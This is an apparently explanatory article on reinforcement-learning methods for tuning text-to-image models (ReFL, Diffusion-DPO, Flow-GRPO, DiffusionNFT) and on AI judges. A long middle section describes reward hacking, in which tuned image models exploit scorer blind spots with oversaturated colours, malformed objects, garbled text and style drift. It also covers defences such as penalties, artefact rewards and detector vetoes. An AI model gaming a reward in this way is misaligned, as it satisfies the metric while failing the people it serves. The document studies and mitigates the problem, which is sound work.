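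Calculating the gradient through a long chain of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, and the gradient can grow out of control, so ReFL calculates it through only one step. To find a suitable step, the researchers had the image model estimate the finished picture at each step of a 40-step run and scored the estimates. Up to step 15, every estimate scored badly. Good pictures began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores separated good pictures from bad ones fairly well.

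One round of training goes like this:

1. The program updates the model on real images and captions with the ordinary loss. This slows overfitting to the reward model.
2. It takes a prompt and denoises from random noise, without tracking gradients, until it reaches a randomly chosen step among roughly the last ten.
3. It runs that step with gradients tracked and jumps straight to an estimate of the finished picture.
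4. The reward model scores the estimate, and the program adjusts the image model's weights to raise the score.

The step has to be random because training on the last one alone was very unstable and gave bad results.

ReFL needs little computing power by current standards, and the original experiment ran on eight GPUs (the processors used for AI training). But it needs a scorer that supplies a gradient, which rules out a program that only counts giraffes. It also trains on late steps, when the layout is already settled, so it could sharpen the doctor's face but probably does little to add a missing tablet.

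The researchers tested ReFL on 466 prompts from real users. People preferred its images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 59% of comparisons. The figure was 55% for a method that filtered the training data by reward, and 40% for one that gave high-reward images more weight in training. The judges followed the same ranking rules as the annotators for the reward model, so the result shows that ReFL made images that better fit those rules. Ordinary users may not share the same preferences.

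### Diffusion-DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), another method from language models, does without a separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical fact about the aim described above. As *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) sets out, the model π* that best meets the aim for a given reward satisfies

reward = β × log(π*(x|c) / π_ref(x|c)) + constant

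Here π*(x|c) is the probability that this best model gives image x for prompt c, and π_ref(x|c) is the original model's probability. Their ratio therefore works as a score. Putting this score into the Bradley–Terry formula makes the constant cancel, because both images in a pair come from the same prompt. A developer can then train the image model directly on people's choices.

That still requires probabilities that are hard to compute for image models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that the exact calculation would have to average over all the denoising paths that could have led to each image. Each path has hundreds of steps, and the calculation would need the probability of each step under both the tuned and the original model. Diffusion-DPO instead uses an upper bound on the loss that needs only one random noise level at a time. It substitutes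 prediction error for probability, because a model that predicts the noise in an image well assigns that image a higher probability.

For each pair, the program adds noise to both images. The model in training and a frozen copy of the original then predict the noise, which gives four squared errors:

Δ = (error on preferred image − frozen copy's error) − (error on rejected image − frozen copy's error)

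penalty = −log σ(−kΔ)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the one in the Bradley–Terry formula. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) writes the loss for a single pair in this form, where k stands here for β and some other scaling factors. Suppose the frozen copy's error is 1.0 on both images, while the tuned model's is 0.9 on the preferred image and 1.1 on the rejected one. Then Δ is −0.2, and with k = 5 the penalty is 0.31, down from 0.69 when the two models were identical.

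A weakness of the formula is that a model can reduce the penalty while getting worse at both images, as long as its error increases more on the rejected one. For example, errors of 1.2 and 1.4 also give a Δ of −0.2.

Diffusion-DPO can run on a stored dataset, which saves the computation of making and scoring new pictures, but it needs a second copy of the model in memory. A bigger drawback is that a stored dataset doesn't show the mistakes the model makes now, particularly if the pictures came from older models. Liu and colleagues tested a version of DPO for flow-matching models, pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring images in each group. It did better when they updated the image-generating model every 40 training steps than when they kept that model fixed. The updated version came second to their own method, Flow-GRPO.

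### Flow-GRPO

Flow-GRPO adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers first used to train language models in mathematical reasoning. The inputs are a set of prompts and any scorer that returns a number. For each prompt, the model makes a group of images, 24 in the original experiments. The program then works out how each image compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

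For example, if the four images in a group have rewards of 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean is 3.5 and the rewards differ from it by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The average of the squared differences is 1.25, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.118. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the last two images more likely and the first two less likely.

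Older algorithms such as PPO usually train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory the second network would need. But the advantages don't reflect whether the whole group is good or how much its images' rewards differ. Rewards of 4.2, 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 would give the same four advantages.

To make an image more or less likely, the program needs probabilities, and a flow-matching model has none to offer for its individual steps. Once the starting noise is fixed, every step follows automatically. Liu and colleagues solve this by adding a little fresh noise at each step:

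next state = μ_θ(x_t) + σ_t √Δt × fresh noise

The first term, μ_θ, is the model's usual step plus a correction. In theory, the correction keeps the overall distribution of pictures the same as before at every noise level. The second term turns each step into a draw from a bell curve centred on μ_θ, which makes the step's probability easy to calculate.

The program can now compare how probable a step is under the current model with how probable it was under the model that made the picture. If r is the ratio of the two and A is the advantage, training tries to increase

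min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) × A)

Clipping limits how much one batch of images can change the model. If δ were 0.1, a step in making an image with an advantage of 1.34 would stop influencing the model once that step was 10% more probable than before. Every step in making an image gets the same advantage. If the doctor is well composed but has six fingers, the steps that set the composition get the same advantage as the ones that drew the hand.

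Generating the images takes most of the computation. Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps during training instead of the 40 they used afterwards, which made training more than four times as fast. The 10-step images had blurred details and shifted colours, but the program only had to compare them with others in the same group. With too little added noise, the images in a group were too similar to learn from, and with too much, they were too degraded to earn any reward. Training ran on 24 GPUs.

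Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 63% to 95% on GenEval and from 59% to 92% on writing requested text correctly. Some of the improvement carried over to new cases. After training on prompts with two to four objects, the model's accuracy on prompts for five or six rose from 13% to 48%. Counting and spelling are unusually easy to check automatically, so these scores are weak evidence of how much people would like the pictures.

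### DiffusionNFT

Flow-GRPO ties training to one kind of sampler and has to store every intermediate state of every image. DiffusionNFT (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs only the finished images and their scores. It adds noise to the images again and trains on them with nearly the same loss as in pre-training, weighted by reward.

The first step is to turn each score into a weight between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues give a version that starts from the group advantages:

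weight = 0.5 + clipped advantage / (2 × clipping limit)

An average image gets a weight of 0.5. With a clipping limit of 5, the four images from the worked example get about 0.37, 0.46, 0.54 and 0.63.

Giving bad images a small weight in the ordinary loss wouldn't be enough, since the model would still learn to make them, only more slowly. DiffusionNFT therefore has two terms:

loss = w‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − w)‖v⁻ − v‖²

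v⁺ = (1 − β)v_old + βv_θ

v⁻ = (1 + β)v_old − βv_θ

Here w is the weight, v is the true velocity for the noisy image, v_old is the prediction of the model that made the image, and v_θ is the current model's prediction. β is a separate setting that controls the strength of the update. When β is 1, v⁺ is the current prediction and v⁻ is its reflection across the old prediction. The first term pulls the current prediction towards v. The second pulls the reflection towards v, which pushes the current prediction away from it.

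If a noisy image were the only training example, the loss would be smallest at v_old + (2w − 1)(v − v_old). For the group of four, that works out as follows:

| Reward | Advantage | Weight | Best prediction, relative to the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.34 | 0.37 | 27% further from this image |
| 3 | −0.45 | 0.46 | 9% further |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 9% closer |
| 5 | 1.34 | 0.63 | 27% closer |

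A higher clipping limit brings all the weights nearer to 0.5 and makes the updates gentler.

When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term, which pushes the model away from bad images, rewards collapsed almost at once. They also had to control how quickly they updated the copy that makes the images to match the model in training. Updating it fully each time gave fast early progress followed by collapse, and updating it very slowly made training impractically slow.

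DiffusionNFT still has to make and score groups of images, and it keeps the old model's weights as well as the current ones. It can use any sampler, though, and doesn't store the intermediate states. In four single-reward comparisons, it was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. It raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 training rounds, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score of 0.24 makes the gain look larger than it is, because the researchers had switched off guidance, a standard sampling aid. With guidance, the untuned model scores 0.63. Like Liu and colleagues, the researchers relied on automatic measures and tested their own method on one fairly small model.

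Researchers have since adapted both methods. *OP-GRPO* (2026) changes GRPO so that a flow-matching model can learn from images made by a different version of itself, and corrects for the mismatch. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer interval. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses models that generate images in only a few steps.

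### The full procedure for Qwen-Image-2.0-RL

Xu and colleagues combined these ideas to tune a commercial model, Qwen-Image-2.0. They trained one copy to generate images from text and another to edit existing images, using reward models they had built for each task. They then merged the two copies.

The team first had the untuned model make a group of images for each candidate prompt, and kept only the prompts where the gap between the best and worst scores was large enough. This addresses a problem in GRPO, which can turn tiny differences between near-identical rewards into large advantages. The team then sorted the prompts into categories with different reward weights, giving fidelity more weight for prompts that ask for lettering, for example.

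During training, the model makes each image in 40 steps with *classifier-free guidance*. This means that it makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. The team tried three ways of using guidance:

- **In both sampling and training.** Training became unstable, and the pictures eventually collapsed into incoherent images.
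- **In neither.** Rewards rose steadily, but the model gradually lost the ability to imitate styles and to draw well-known people.
- **In sampling only.** Training stayed stable, and the model kept those abilities.

They adopted the last option. The published evidence is a set of example pictures, but the failures they describe are severe enough that examples are fairly convincing.

The reward models run on separate servers and score the images while the image model keeps working. For each reward, the program subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then combines the results using the category's weights. Standardizing the scores before combining them prevents a reward that runs from 1 to 5 from dominating one that runs from 0 to 1 just because its numbers are bigger.

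When the team tried training on all 40 steps, reward hacking ruined the model within a few rounds. They instead used a subset that favours the noisiest steps, which decide the layout and are harder to exploit. ReFL, by contrast, trains only on steps near the end.

Xu and colleagues say their framework is based on GRPO and print the losses of both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, but don't say clearly which one they trained with. Their sampler adds no fresh noise during its 40 steps, which fits DiffusionNFT better because Flow-GRPO's probabilities depend on such noise.

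The last stage merges the two copies through *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate teachers on pictures that the student itself is making. The student starts as the untuned model and works through all the steps of a picture. At each step, the program compares its predicted velocity with the prediction that the teacher would make from the same state:

loss = sum over steps of ‖v_student − v_teacher‖²

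The generation copy teaches the student to make pictures, and the editing copy teaches it to edit them. Training follows the student's own path so that the student learns what the teacher would do after the student's own mistakes. This stage uses no reward model. The teachers use guidance and the student doesn't, so the student also learns to reproduce the effect of guidance with a single prediction per step.

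The team also tried a simpler option, training one model on both tasks and all the rewards at once. This mixed model improved on the original, but in the examples they print, the distilled model has sharper detail and follows prompts more accurately. In editing, the mixed model sometimes changed people's faces or left complicated edits unfinished. The team doesn't report how often people preferred one model to the other.

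People did vote on the finished model, which gained 78 Elo points in generation and 93 in editing, where it rose from 1256 to 1349. At that rating, it should win about 63% of editing votes against the original. The votes measure the effect of the whole procedure, so they don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from distillation.

The model also gained 2.61 points on Qwen-Image-Bench, a test that an AI judge scores out of 100, going from 55.23 to 57.84. The gains were uneven:

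| Qwen-Image-Bench category | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | 6.72 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | 4.29 |
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | 2.10 |
| Alignment with the prompt | 57.64 | 59.28 | 1.64 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | 1.57 |

Aesthetics and alignment improved least, although each had its own reward model, possibly because Alibaba's reward models and its benchmark judge score these qualities by different criteria. The tuned model still scored well below OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which led the team's comparison with 64.69.

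### Where this stage comes in other pipelines

Developers generally tune on rewards late, after some supervised training on good examples. This makes sense for methods that compare a model's own images, because the model learns little from a group in which every image is bad.

*Seedream 2.0* (2025), from TikTok's owner ByteDance, describes training in several stages. After pre-training, the team continues training on a smaller and better set of images, because the pre-training images follow very different standards of beauty. Supervised fine-tuning comes next, then RLHF. After that, the team adds a language model that rewrites users' prompts. This rewriter gets its own round of RLHF, so human feedback shapes the prompts as well as the images. Finally, a refiner model enlarges the picture and repairs small structural errors.

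According to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), Tencent started with a pre-trained language model and extended it to understand and generate images. The model has more than 80 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. Tencent then fine-tuned and post-trained it solely for image generation. The fine-tuning included examples in which the model reasons about a request and rewrites it in more detail before drawing, so HunyuanImage 3.0 learns to rewrite prompts itself. Seedream 2.0 uses a separate model for this, added after the image model's RLHF.

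## What happens when a model learns to exploit the score

Tuning strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the picture. If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to brighter colours, the colours can keep getting brighter long after people have stopped liking the result. This is called reward hacking, and it requires only a gap between the score and what people want, not any intent on the image model's part.

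### What counts as reward hacking

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, describe reward hacking as a rise in reward scores while people judge the images to be worse. That leaves open what the images have to be worse than. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a stricter definition in two parts:

1. A score is a *proxy* for true quality if the two correlate across the original model's outputs.
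2. Reward hacking occurs when a model tuned on the proxy has lower average true quality than the original model.

The first part excludes scores that were poor measures of quality from the start. Tuning a model on the exact opposite of quality would make it worse, but that wouldn't be exploiting a loophole. The second part sets a threshold, so a model that improves, but less than its developers hoped, doesn't count.

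One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of all vehicles. With ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys, so speed is a reasonable proxy for journey time. After training, the self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramps. This speeds up traffic on the motorway and raises the average, but the cars on the ramps stay stuck, and journey times are far longer than before.

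No one can measure the true quality of a picture directly, so researchers estimate it with human votes or reward models not used in training. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the training reward and a separate measure, PickScore, rose together at first, but PickScore later stalled or fell. The image model had begun to add people to scenes that didn't call for them, and to drift towards an anime style whenever the prompt didn't ask for a realistic picture.

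### Why tuning finds the scorer's mistakes

A reward model is reliable only on pictures similar to the ones people judged, so a high score on unfamiliar pictures may mean very little. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that tuning can quickly push the image model towards such unfamiliar pictures. Rule-based scores have a different weakness, which is that they measure only one thing. When He and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to reward legible lettering, the model made noisy, unrealistic shopfronts with blurred backgrounds.

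The standard training aim, reward minus a KL penalty, shows how a small scoring error grows. For two images of the same prompt, the model that best meets this aim satisfies

P(image 1) / P(image 2) = P₀(image 1) / P₀(image 2) × e^((score 1 − score 2)/β)

where P₀ is the original model's probability and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to draw a doctor with normal hands and one with six fingers and richer colours, and the reward model scores the second 0.5 higher. With β at 0.5, the tuned model draws the six-fingered doctor 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, it does so about 148 times as often.

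In this formula, a picture that the original model would never make keeps a probability of zero, but real training doesn't guarantee this. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, argue that preference training can push a flow-matching model's results outside the range of images it learned in pre-training. They see a particular risk in methods like DPO, which push the model away from rejected images without specifying where it should go instead. They prove that an update leaves the original range under a certain condition, but they don't prove that every update meets that condition. Their remedy adds a term that ties training to the preferred image in each pair.

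### The case for and against staying close to the original

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm a proxy can do:

gain in true quality ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here r is the correlation between score and quality on the original model's outputs, and both gains are measured in standard deviations across those outputs. The χ² divergence measures how far the tuned model's outputs have moved from the original's. It grows very quickly when outputs that used to be rare become common.

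If r is 0.8, the score has risen by 1.5 and χ² is 4, the square root is 1.2. True quality must then have risen by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If χ² is 9 for the same rise in score, the square root is 1.8 and the bound is about −0.38, so the formula no longer rules out a loss. With a better proxy, the model can move further before the formula stops ruling out a loss.

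They also tested penalties on a language model, using a larger reward model as a proxy for true quality. The untuned model scored 16.4. Tuning without a penalty lowered this to 9.2, while tuning with the usual KL penalty gave 16.8 and with a χ² penalty 16.9. Almost any penalty was much better than none, and the choice between these two mattered far less.

According to He and colleagues, a constant penalty for departing from a reference copy of the original model also blocks real improvements, since people tune the original because it isn't very good. They also argue that the penalty can come to dominate training as the model improves. They apply it only to the most suspicious images, about 10% of each batch. To find these, they calculate the share of the batch that an image beats on the training reward and subtract the average share it beats on two other reward models. An image that beats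 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 40% and 30% on the others has a gap of 0.60, which marks it as suspicious. From time to time, they also replace the reference copy with a recent version of the tuned model.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that training methods that add noise back to finished images, such as DiffusionNFT, learn faster but can let the model drift away from the original, which makes reward hacking more likely.

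Checking a model's outputs with other reward models can expose some faults. When Ba and colleagues tuned an image model for 400 steps on CLIP's text-matching score, that score rose by 7.3% while two human-preference scores fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. But this check fails when all the reward models miss the same fault.

### What each reward did to Janus-Pro

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found such a blind spot by tuning DeepSeek's Janus-Pro on different rewards. Janus-Pro builds an image token by token instead of denoising it. One version learned from HPS, an early human preference score. A second learned from Grounding DINO, an object detector, and a third from ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth used both HPS and Grounding DINO. Training ran for about 3,000 steps,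 but the HPS version's measurements began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

Each version improved mainly on measures similar to its own reward. HPS led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and made the model worse at putting the right objects in the right places. The detector and ORM led to bare scenes built around the requested objects, with less variety and realism, which makes sense because a detector doesn't reward backgrounds. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier results, but the colours were still oversaturated.

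All four versions also produced malformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the scorers could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had judged one sound and the other malformed. A scorer got one point for giving the sound image a higher score and half a point for a tie.

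| Scorer | Sound image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

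With only 202 pairs, HPS's 53% is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The first two scorers did worse than chance, so tuning on either could favour malformed images. Grounding DINO and ORM mostly gave both images the same score. An object detector only has to recognise a racket, and it can still do so when the racket is bent.

### A reward for sound objects

ArtifactReward, the scorer in the last row, is Hong and colleagues' own. It asks an existing vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic faults, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The vision-language model itself needs no further training. Instead, software improves the question:

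1. It tries a question on about 200 images that people have labelled as sound or malformed.
2. It collects the images that the model got wrong.
3. A language model suggests reasons for the errors and writes new versions of the question.
4. The software keeps the versions that best predict the labels and repeats the process.

The first question was a single vague sentence about unrealistic artefacts. Hong and colleagues print an example of a final version, which lists things to look for, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. They don't say whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used to improve the question, so 80% may be too high.

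They then added ArtifactReward to each training run. These are the results for the larger version of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scores the images:

| Training reward | Realism alone | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics alone | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
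| ORM | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The untuned model scored 0.55 on both measures. Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in all four runs but reduced aesthetics in three, probably because the colours became less vivid. AI judges measured these gains, and Hong and colleagues report no human votes on the tuned models.

Results on the same benchmark complicate the claim that every reward led to reward hacking. Of the eight runs without ArtifactReward, covering two sizes of Janus-Pro and four reward settings, only the larger model tuned on HPS had a lower overall WISE score than the untuned model. The other seven would not count as reward hacking on this measure under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The evidence that these rewards failed to remove malformed objects is stronger than the evidence that they caused them.

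### Three rewards in one recipe

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that adding a human preference score as a reward alongside GenEval, the object test, delayed reward hacking and made it milder. It also reports that shortcuts could still take over in a long enough run, so developers still had to stop training early.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, an October 2026 paper from Arena, combines three rewards. The researchers had first tuned FLUX.2-dev only on the preference score learned from Arena's votes. The tuned model's best win rate against the original was 0.507, which is no real improvement. Its pictures remained attractive but left out more and more of what the prompts described. A single preference score allows this because a gain in beauty can offset a missing object.

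The second reward is a checklist of requested content. Before training, an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, turned 10,000 prompts into about 182,000 yes/no questions, or 18 per prompt on average. One prompt is for a colouring-book page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Its checklist covers whether there are skulls, whether they are tiny and whether they are part of the mandala. If there are no skulls, the other two questions count as failed. During training, a vision-language model answers the questions, and the reward is the proportion of "yes" answers.

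A model can also exploit this reward by adding objects that make the requested things easier to recognise. One prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but a model tuned on preference and the checklist also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

The third reward covers constraints, using questions about things that shouldn't be in the image. It applies only to strict prompts, which leave little room for invention. An AI classifier labelled 3,140 of the prompts as strict, including one for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background". "Cat in red moccasins" counts as open, so the model may add scenery. To check the classifier, two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with it on strict versus not strict 89.5% of the time. When the researchers applied the constraint reward to every prompt, it removed clutter but could also reduce a background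 to flat white.

The program standardizes the three rewards, adds them with equal weight and trains the model with DiffusionNFT.

### The failure audit and the veto

The researchers then reviewed 205 failures of the best model trained this way and found two recurring faults. The model added garbled lettering that no one had asked for, such as nonsense text on a napkin, and it drifted towards photorealism. When prompted for a scene in the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish children's illustrator, it produced an image that looked like a photograph.

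They wrote a detector for each fault, and the vision-language model that answers the checklists runs both. The lettering detector checks a single image for garbled, misspelled or needlessly repeated text. Excessive photorealism is harder to judge from one image, so the second detector compares the new image with one that the original model made from the same prompt and picks the one that looks more like a photograph. It compares them in both orders, in case the order affects the answer. This detector runs only when photorealism would conflict with the request.

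If either detector fires, the program cancels any positive preference score:

adjusted score = score − v × max(score, 0)

Here v is 1 if a detector fires and 0 otherwise. An image with a preference score of +1.2 and garbled text gets 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. An image with a score of −0.5 and garbled text gets −0.5 − 0 = −0.5. An image with no detected fault keeps its score. The veto doesn't change the other two rewards, so a vetoed image can still receive a reward for containing what the user asked for.

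The obvious alternative is a bonus for every image that passes the detectors. With a 1-point bonus, a dull picture with a preference score of −0.5 rises to +0.5 just for having no bad lettering, while the attractive picture with garbled text keeps its +1.2. With the veto, the dull picture stays at −0.5 and the garbled one drops to 0. Passing the detectors adds nothing to an image's score, and garbled text can no longer raise it.

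In training, the veto led to a win rate of 0.635 over the original model (95% confidence interval 0.609 to 0.660), and the bonus led to 0.526 (0.499 to 0.553). The veto also did better when the researchers used PickScore as the preference reward and when GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The Arena researchers attribute this to the bonus giving the model another target to exploit. That is plausible, but a bonus also lets the model keep gaining reward from the original exploit, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

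### What the detectors added

The win rates for the whole series of experiments, as judged by Gemini, are less flattering to the detectors:

| Rewards used to tune FLUX.2-dev | Win rate over the original |
|---|---|
| Checklist only | 0.366 |
| Preference only | 0.507 |
| Preference and checklist | 0.589 |
| The same, with constraints on every prompt | 0.605 |
| The same, with constraints on strict prompts only | 0.642 |
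| The same, with detectors as a bonus | 0.526 |
| The same, with detectors as a veto | 0.635 |
| Average of the 0.642 and 0.635 models | 0.660 |

The veto did much better than the bonus, but no better than using no detectors. It mostly changed which comparisons the model won. The model without detectors clearly lost to the original on 204 of 1,000 prompts and the model with the veto on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. The veto model won more often through clean lettering and fidelity to the prompt, and the model without detectors more often through composition. The researchers therefore averaged the two runs' weight changes. Averaging two versions from the veto run alone gave 0.644, so most of the benefit probably came from combining different rewards.

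The averaged model gained 69 points in blind human votes, going from 1132.8 to 1202.1. The model without detectors had already reached 1190.3, which accounts for about five-sixths of that gain. The remaining 12 points are within the final rating's margin of error of 13, so the votes support the recipe but don't show that the veto helped.

The tuned FLUX.2-dev's rating of 1202 is good for a model with public weights but well short of the best. On Arena's June leaderboard (2026), an open model from Ideogram scored 1204 and OpenAI's leading model scored 1385. With a gap of 183 points, the tuned model should win about 26% of votes against OpenAI's.

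### How far the recipe has been shown to work

The researchers tried the three rewards on two base models, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. Training on the preference reward alone made Ideogram-4 much worse, with a win rate of 0.266, while the full set of rewards reached 0.553. Human voters rated the tuned version at about 1224 and the original at 1204. The researchers saw no clear reward hacking in Ideogram-4, so they added no detectors, and the veto has been tested only on FLUX.2-dev.

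They ran each version with a single random seed, so the confidence intervals account for variation in the test prompts but not between training runs. Variation between runs could easily matter for a difference as small as 0.642 against 0.635. They also saved each model at five points in training and reported the best result on the test prompts, which slightly inflates the figures. On 791 prompts from another source, the models with and without the veto tied at 0.563, and the average of the two reached 0.601.

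A larger problem is that each detector covers a fault that someone has already noticed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists many others that researchers have seen in image and video generators, including grid patterns, asymmetrical faces, gigantic lettering, blank images and motionless videos. The faults also depend on the model and the reward. Tuning damaged Ideogram-4's lettering, so the Arena researchers gave it a separate reward for correct text. FLUX.2-dev drifted from illustration towards photographs, whereas the model in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* drifted towards anime, which a detector for excessive photorealism would miss.

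## AI judges in place of human ones

The Arena recipe used an AI judge, a model that reads images and text and rates outputs in place of a person, to answer the checklist questions. Human judges would be largely impractical at the scale of training. The main tuning run in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* had about 18 questions for each of its roughly 173,000 images, so it could need about 3.1 million answers. A person who took ten seconds per answer would need more than 8,000 hours, and training would have to pause after every round until the answers arrived.

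AI judges are fast, and on some tasks they agree with people fairly often. *ProBench* (2025) tests models on questions that users ask about images. GPT-4o took a few seconds to compare two models' answers and agreed with human annotators 79.9% of the time.

Human choices also have a weakness that a bigger budget doesn't fix. Even the preferred image may be faulty, as Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*. If both images show a doctor with malformed hands, the label still marks one of them as the one to imitate.

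An ordinary reward model also replaces people, but only after they have labelled a large dataset. Newer methods require less from people, who may write rules for a model to apply, label a small starting set, or label nothing.

### Written rules, applied by a model

In the Arena recipe, Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the 10,000 training prompts as strict, neutral or open. Two authors checked its labels on 400 evaluation prompts and agreed with 77.8% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). They agreed with it 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict, which is the only distinction training depends on.

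A classifier that never labelled a prompt "strict" would have been right about 70% of the time, which makes the 89.5% less impressive. The authors disagreed with Gemini on 20 of the 120 prompts it labelled strict, and considered 8 of those 20 open. Mistakes like these in the training set would penalise the image model for additions that the user had left room for.

Nobody made a similar check of the 182,000 questions about requested content, which Gemini also wrote. The Arena researchers list this as a limitation.

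A person can still change the outcome under this arrangement, because Gemini produced the labels and questions once, before training, and a developer could correct any of them. Reviewing 10,000 labels is manageable, but reviewing 182,000 questions would be about as much work as collecting one of the early preference datasets.

### AutoRubric-T2I: rules learned from a few hundred choices

Rules that seem sensible to researchers may not match what people prefer. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, had a model write the rules and used human choices to decide which ones to keep:

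1. Software selects 256 pairs of images from HPSv3's dataset or from Pick-a-Pic. It favours pairs with a clear winner and prompts on varied subjects.
2. Gemini 3 Flash looks at each prompt, both images and the human choice. It explains why people might prefer the winner and turns the explanation into general rules.
3. A smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, checks every image against every rule. An image's score on a rule is the probability that the model assigns to "yes".
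4. A regression finds the weights with which the rule scores best predict the human choices.
5. Gemini examines 16 pairs that the weighted rules still get wrong and proposes new rules.

Steps 3 to 5 run for ten rounds, and the researchers keep the version that does best on a separate set of human choices. An image's total score is the sum of its rule scores, each multiplied by the rule's weight. The regression looks for the weights that minimise

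sum over pairs of −log σ(chosen image's total − rejected image's total) + λ × sum of |weights|

The first part is the Bradley–Terry penalty. The second part penalizes every weight, so rules that add little get a weight of zero. The program then keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights. Kao and colleagues also tried allowing negative weights, but this meant an image could lose points for satisfying a rule, and the results were slightly worse.

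The finished rules are easy to read. In one set learned from HPSv3's dataset, the top rule is that lighting should be realistic and sophisticated, and it has a weight of 1.52. A rule about including every requested object has a weight of 0.50. Suppose a beautifully lit picture of a doctor without the requested tablet scores 0.9 on lighting and 0.2 on objects, while a dull picture with the tablet scores 0.4 and 0.9. On these two rules alone, the weighted totals are 1.47 and 1.06, so the picture without the tablet wins. Another rule, with a weight of 0.76, puts composition and atmosphere ahead of object counts when the picture looks much better. A rule against leaving out objects to make a scene more attractive has a weight of only 0.02.

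This method gives people the most control of the three. A developer who objects to the rule about atmosphere can delete it or change its weight without collecting new labels, and each choice an annotator makes has more influence among 256 pairs than among a million. Kao and colleagues present the readable weights as a way to find and correct biases, but they report no experiment in which people edited the rules.

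They tested agreement with people on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which has 1,000 pairs of generated images that experts have compared:

| Judge | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, scoring one image at a time | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, comparing two images | 59.4% |
| HPSv3 | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with learned rules | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, comparing two images | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with learned rules | 71.4% |

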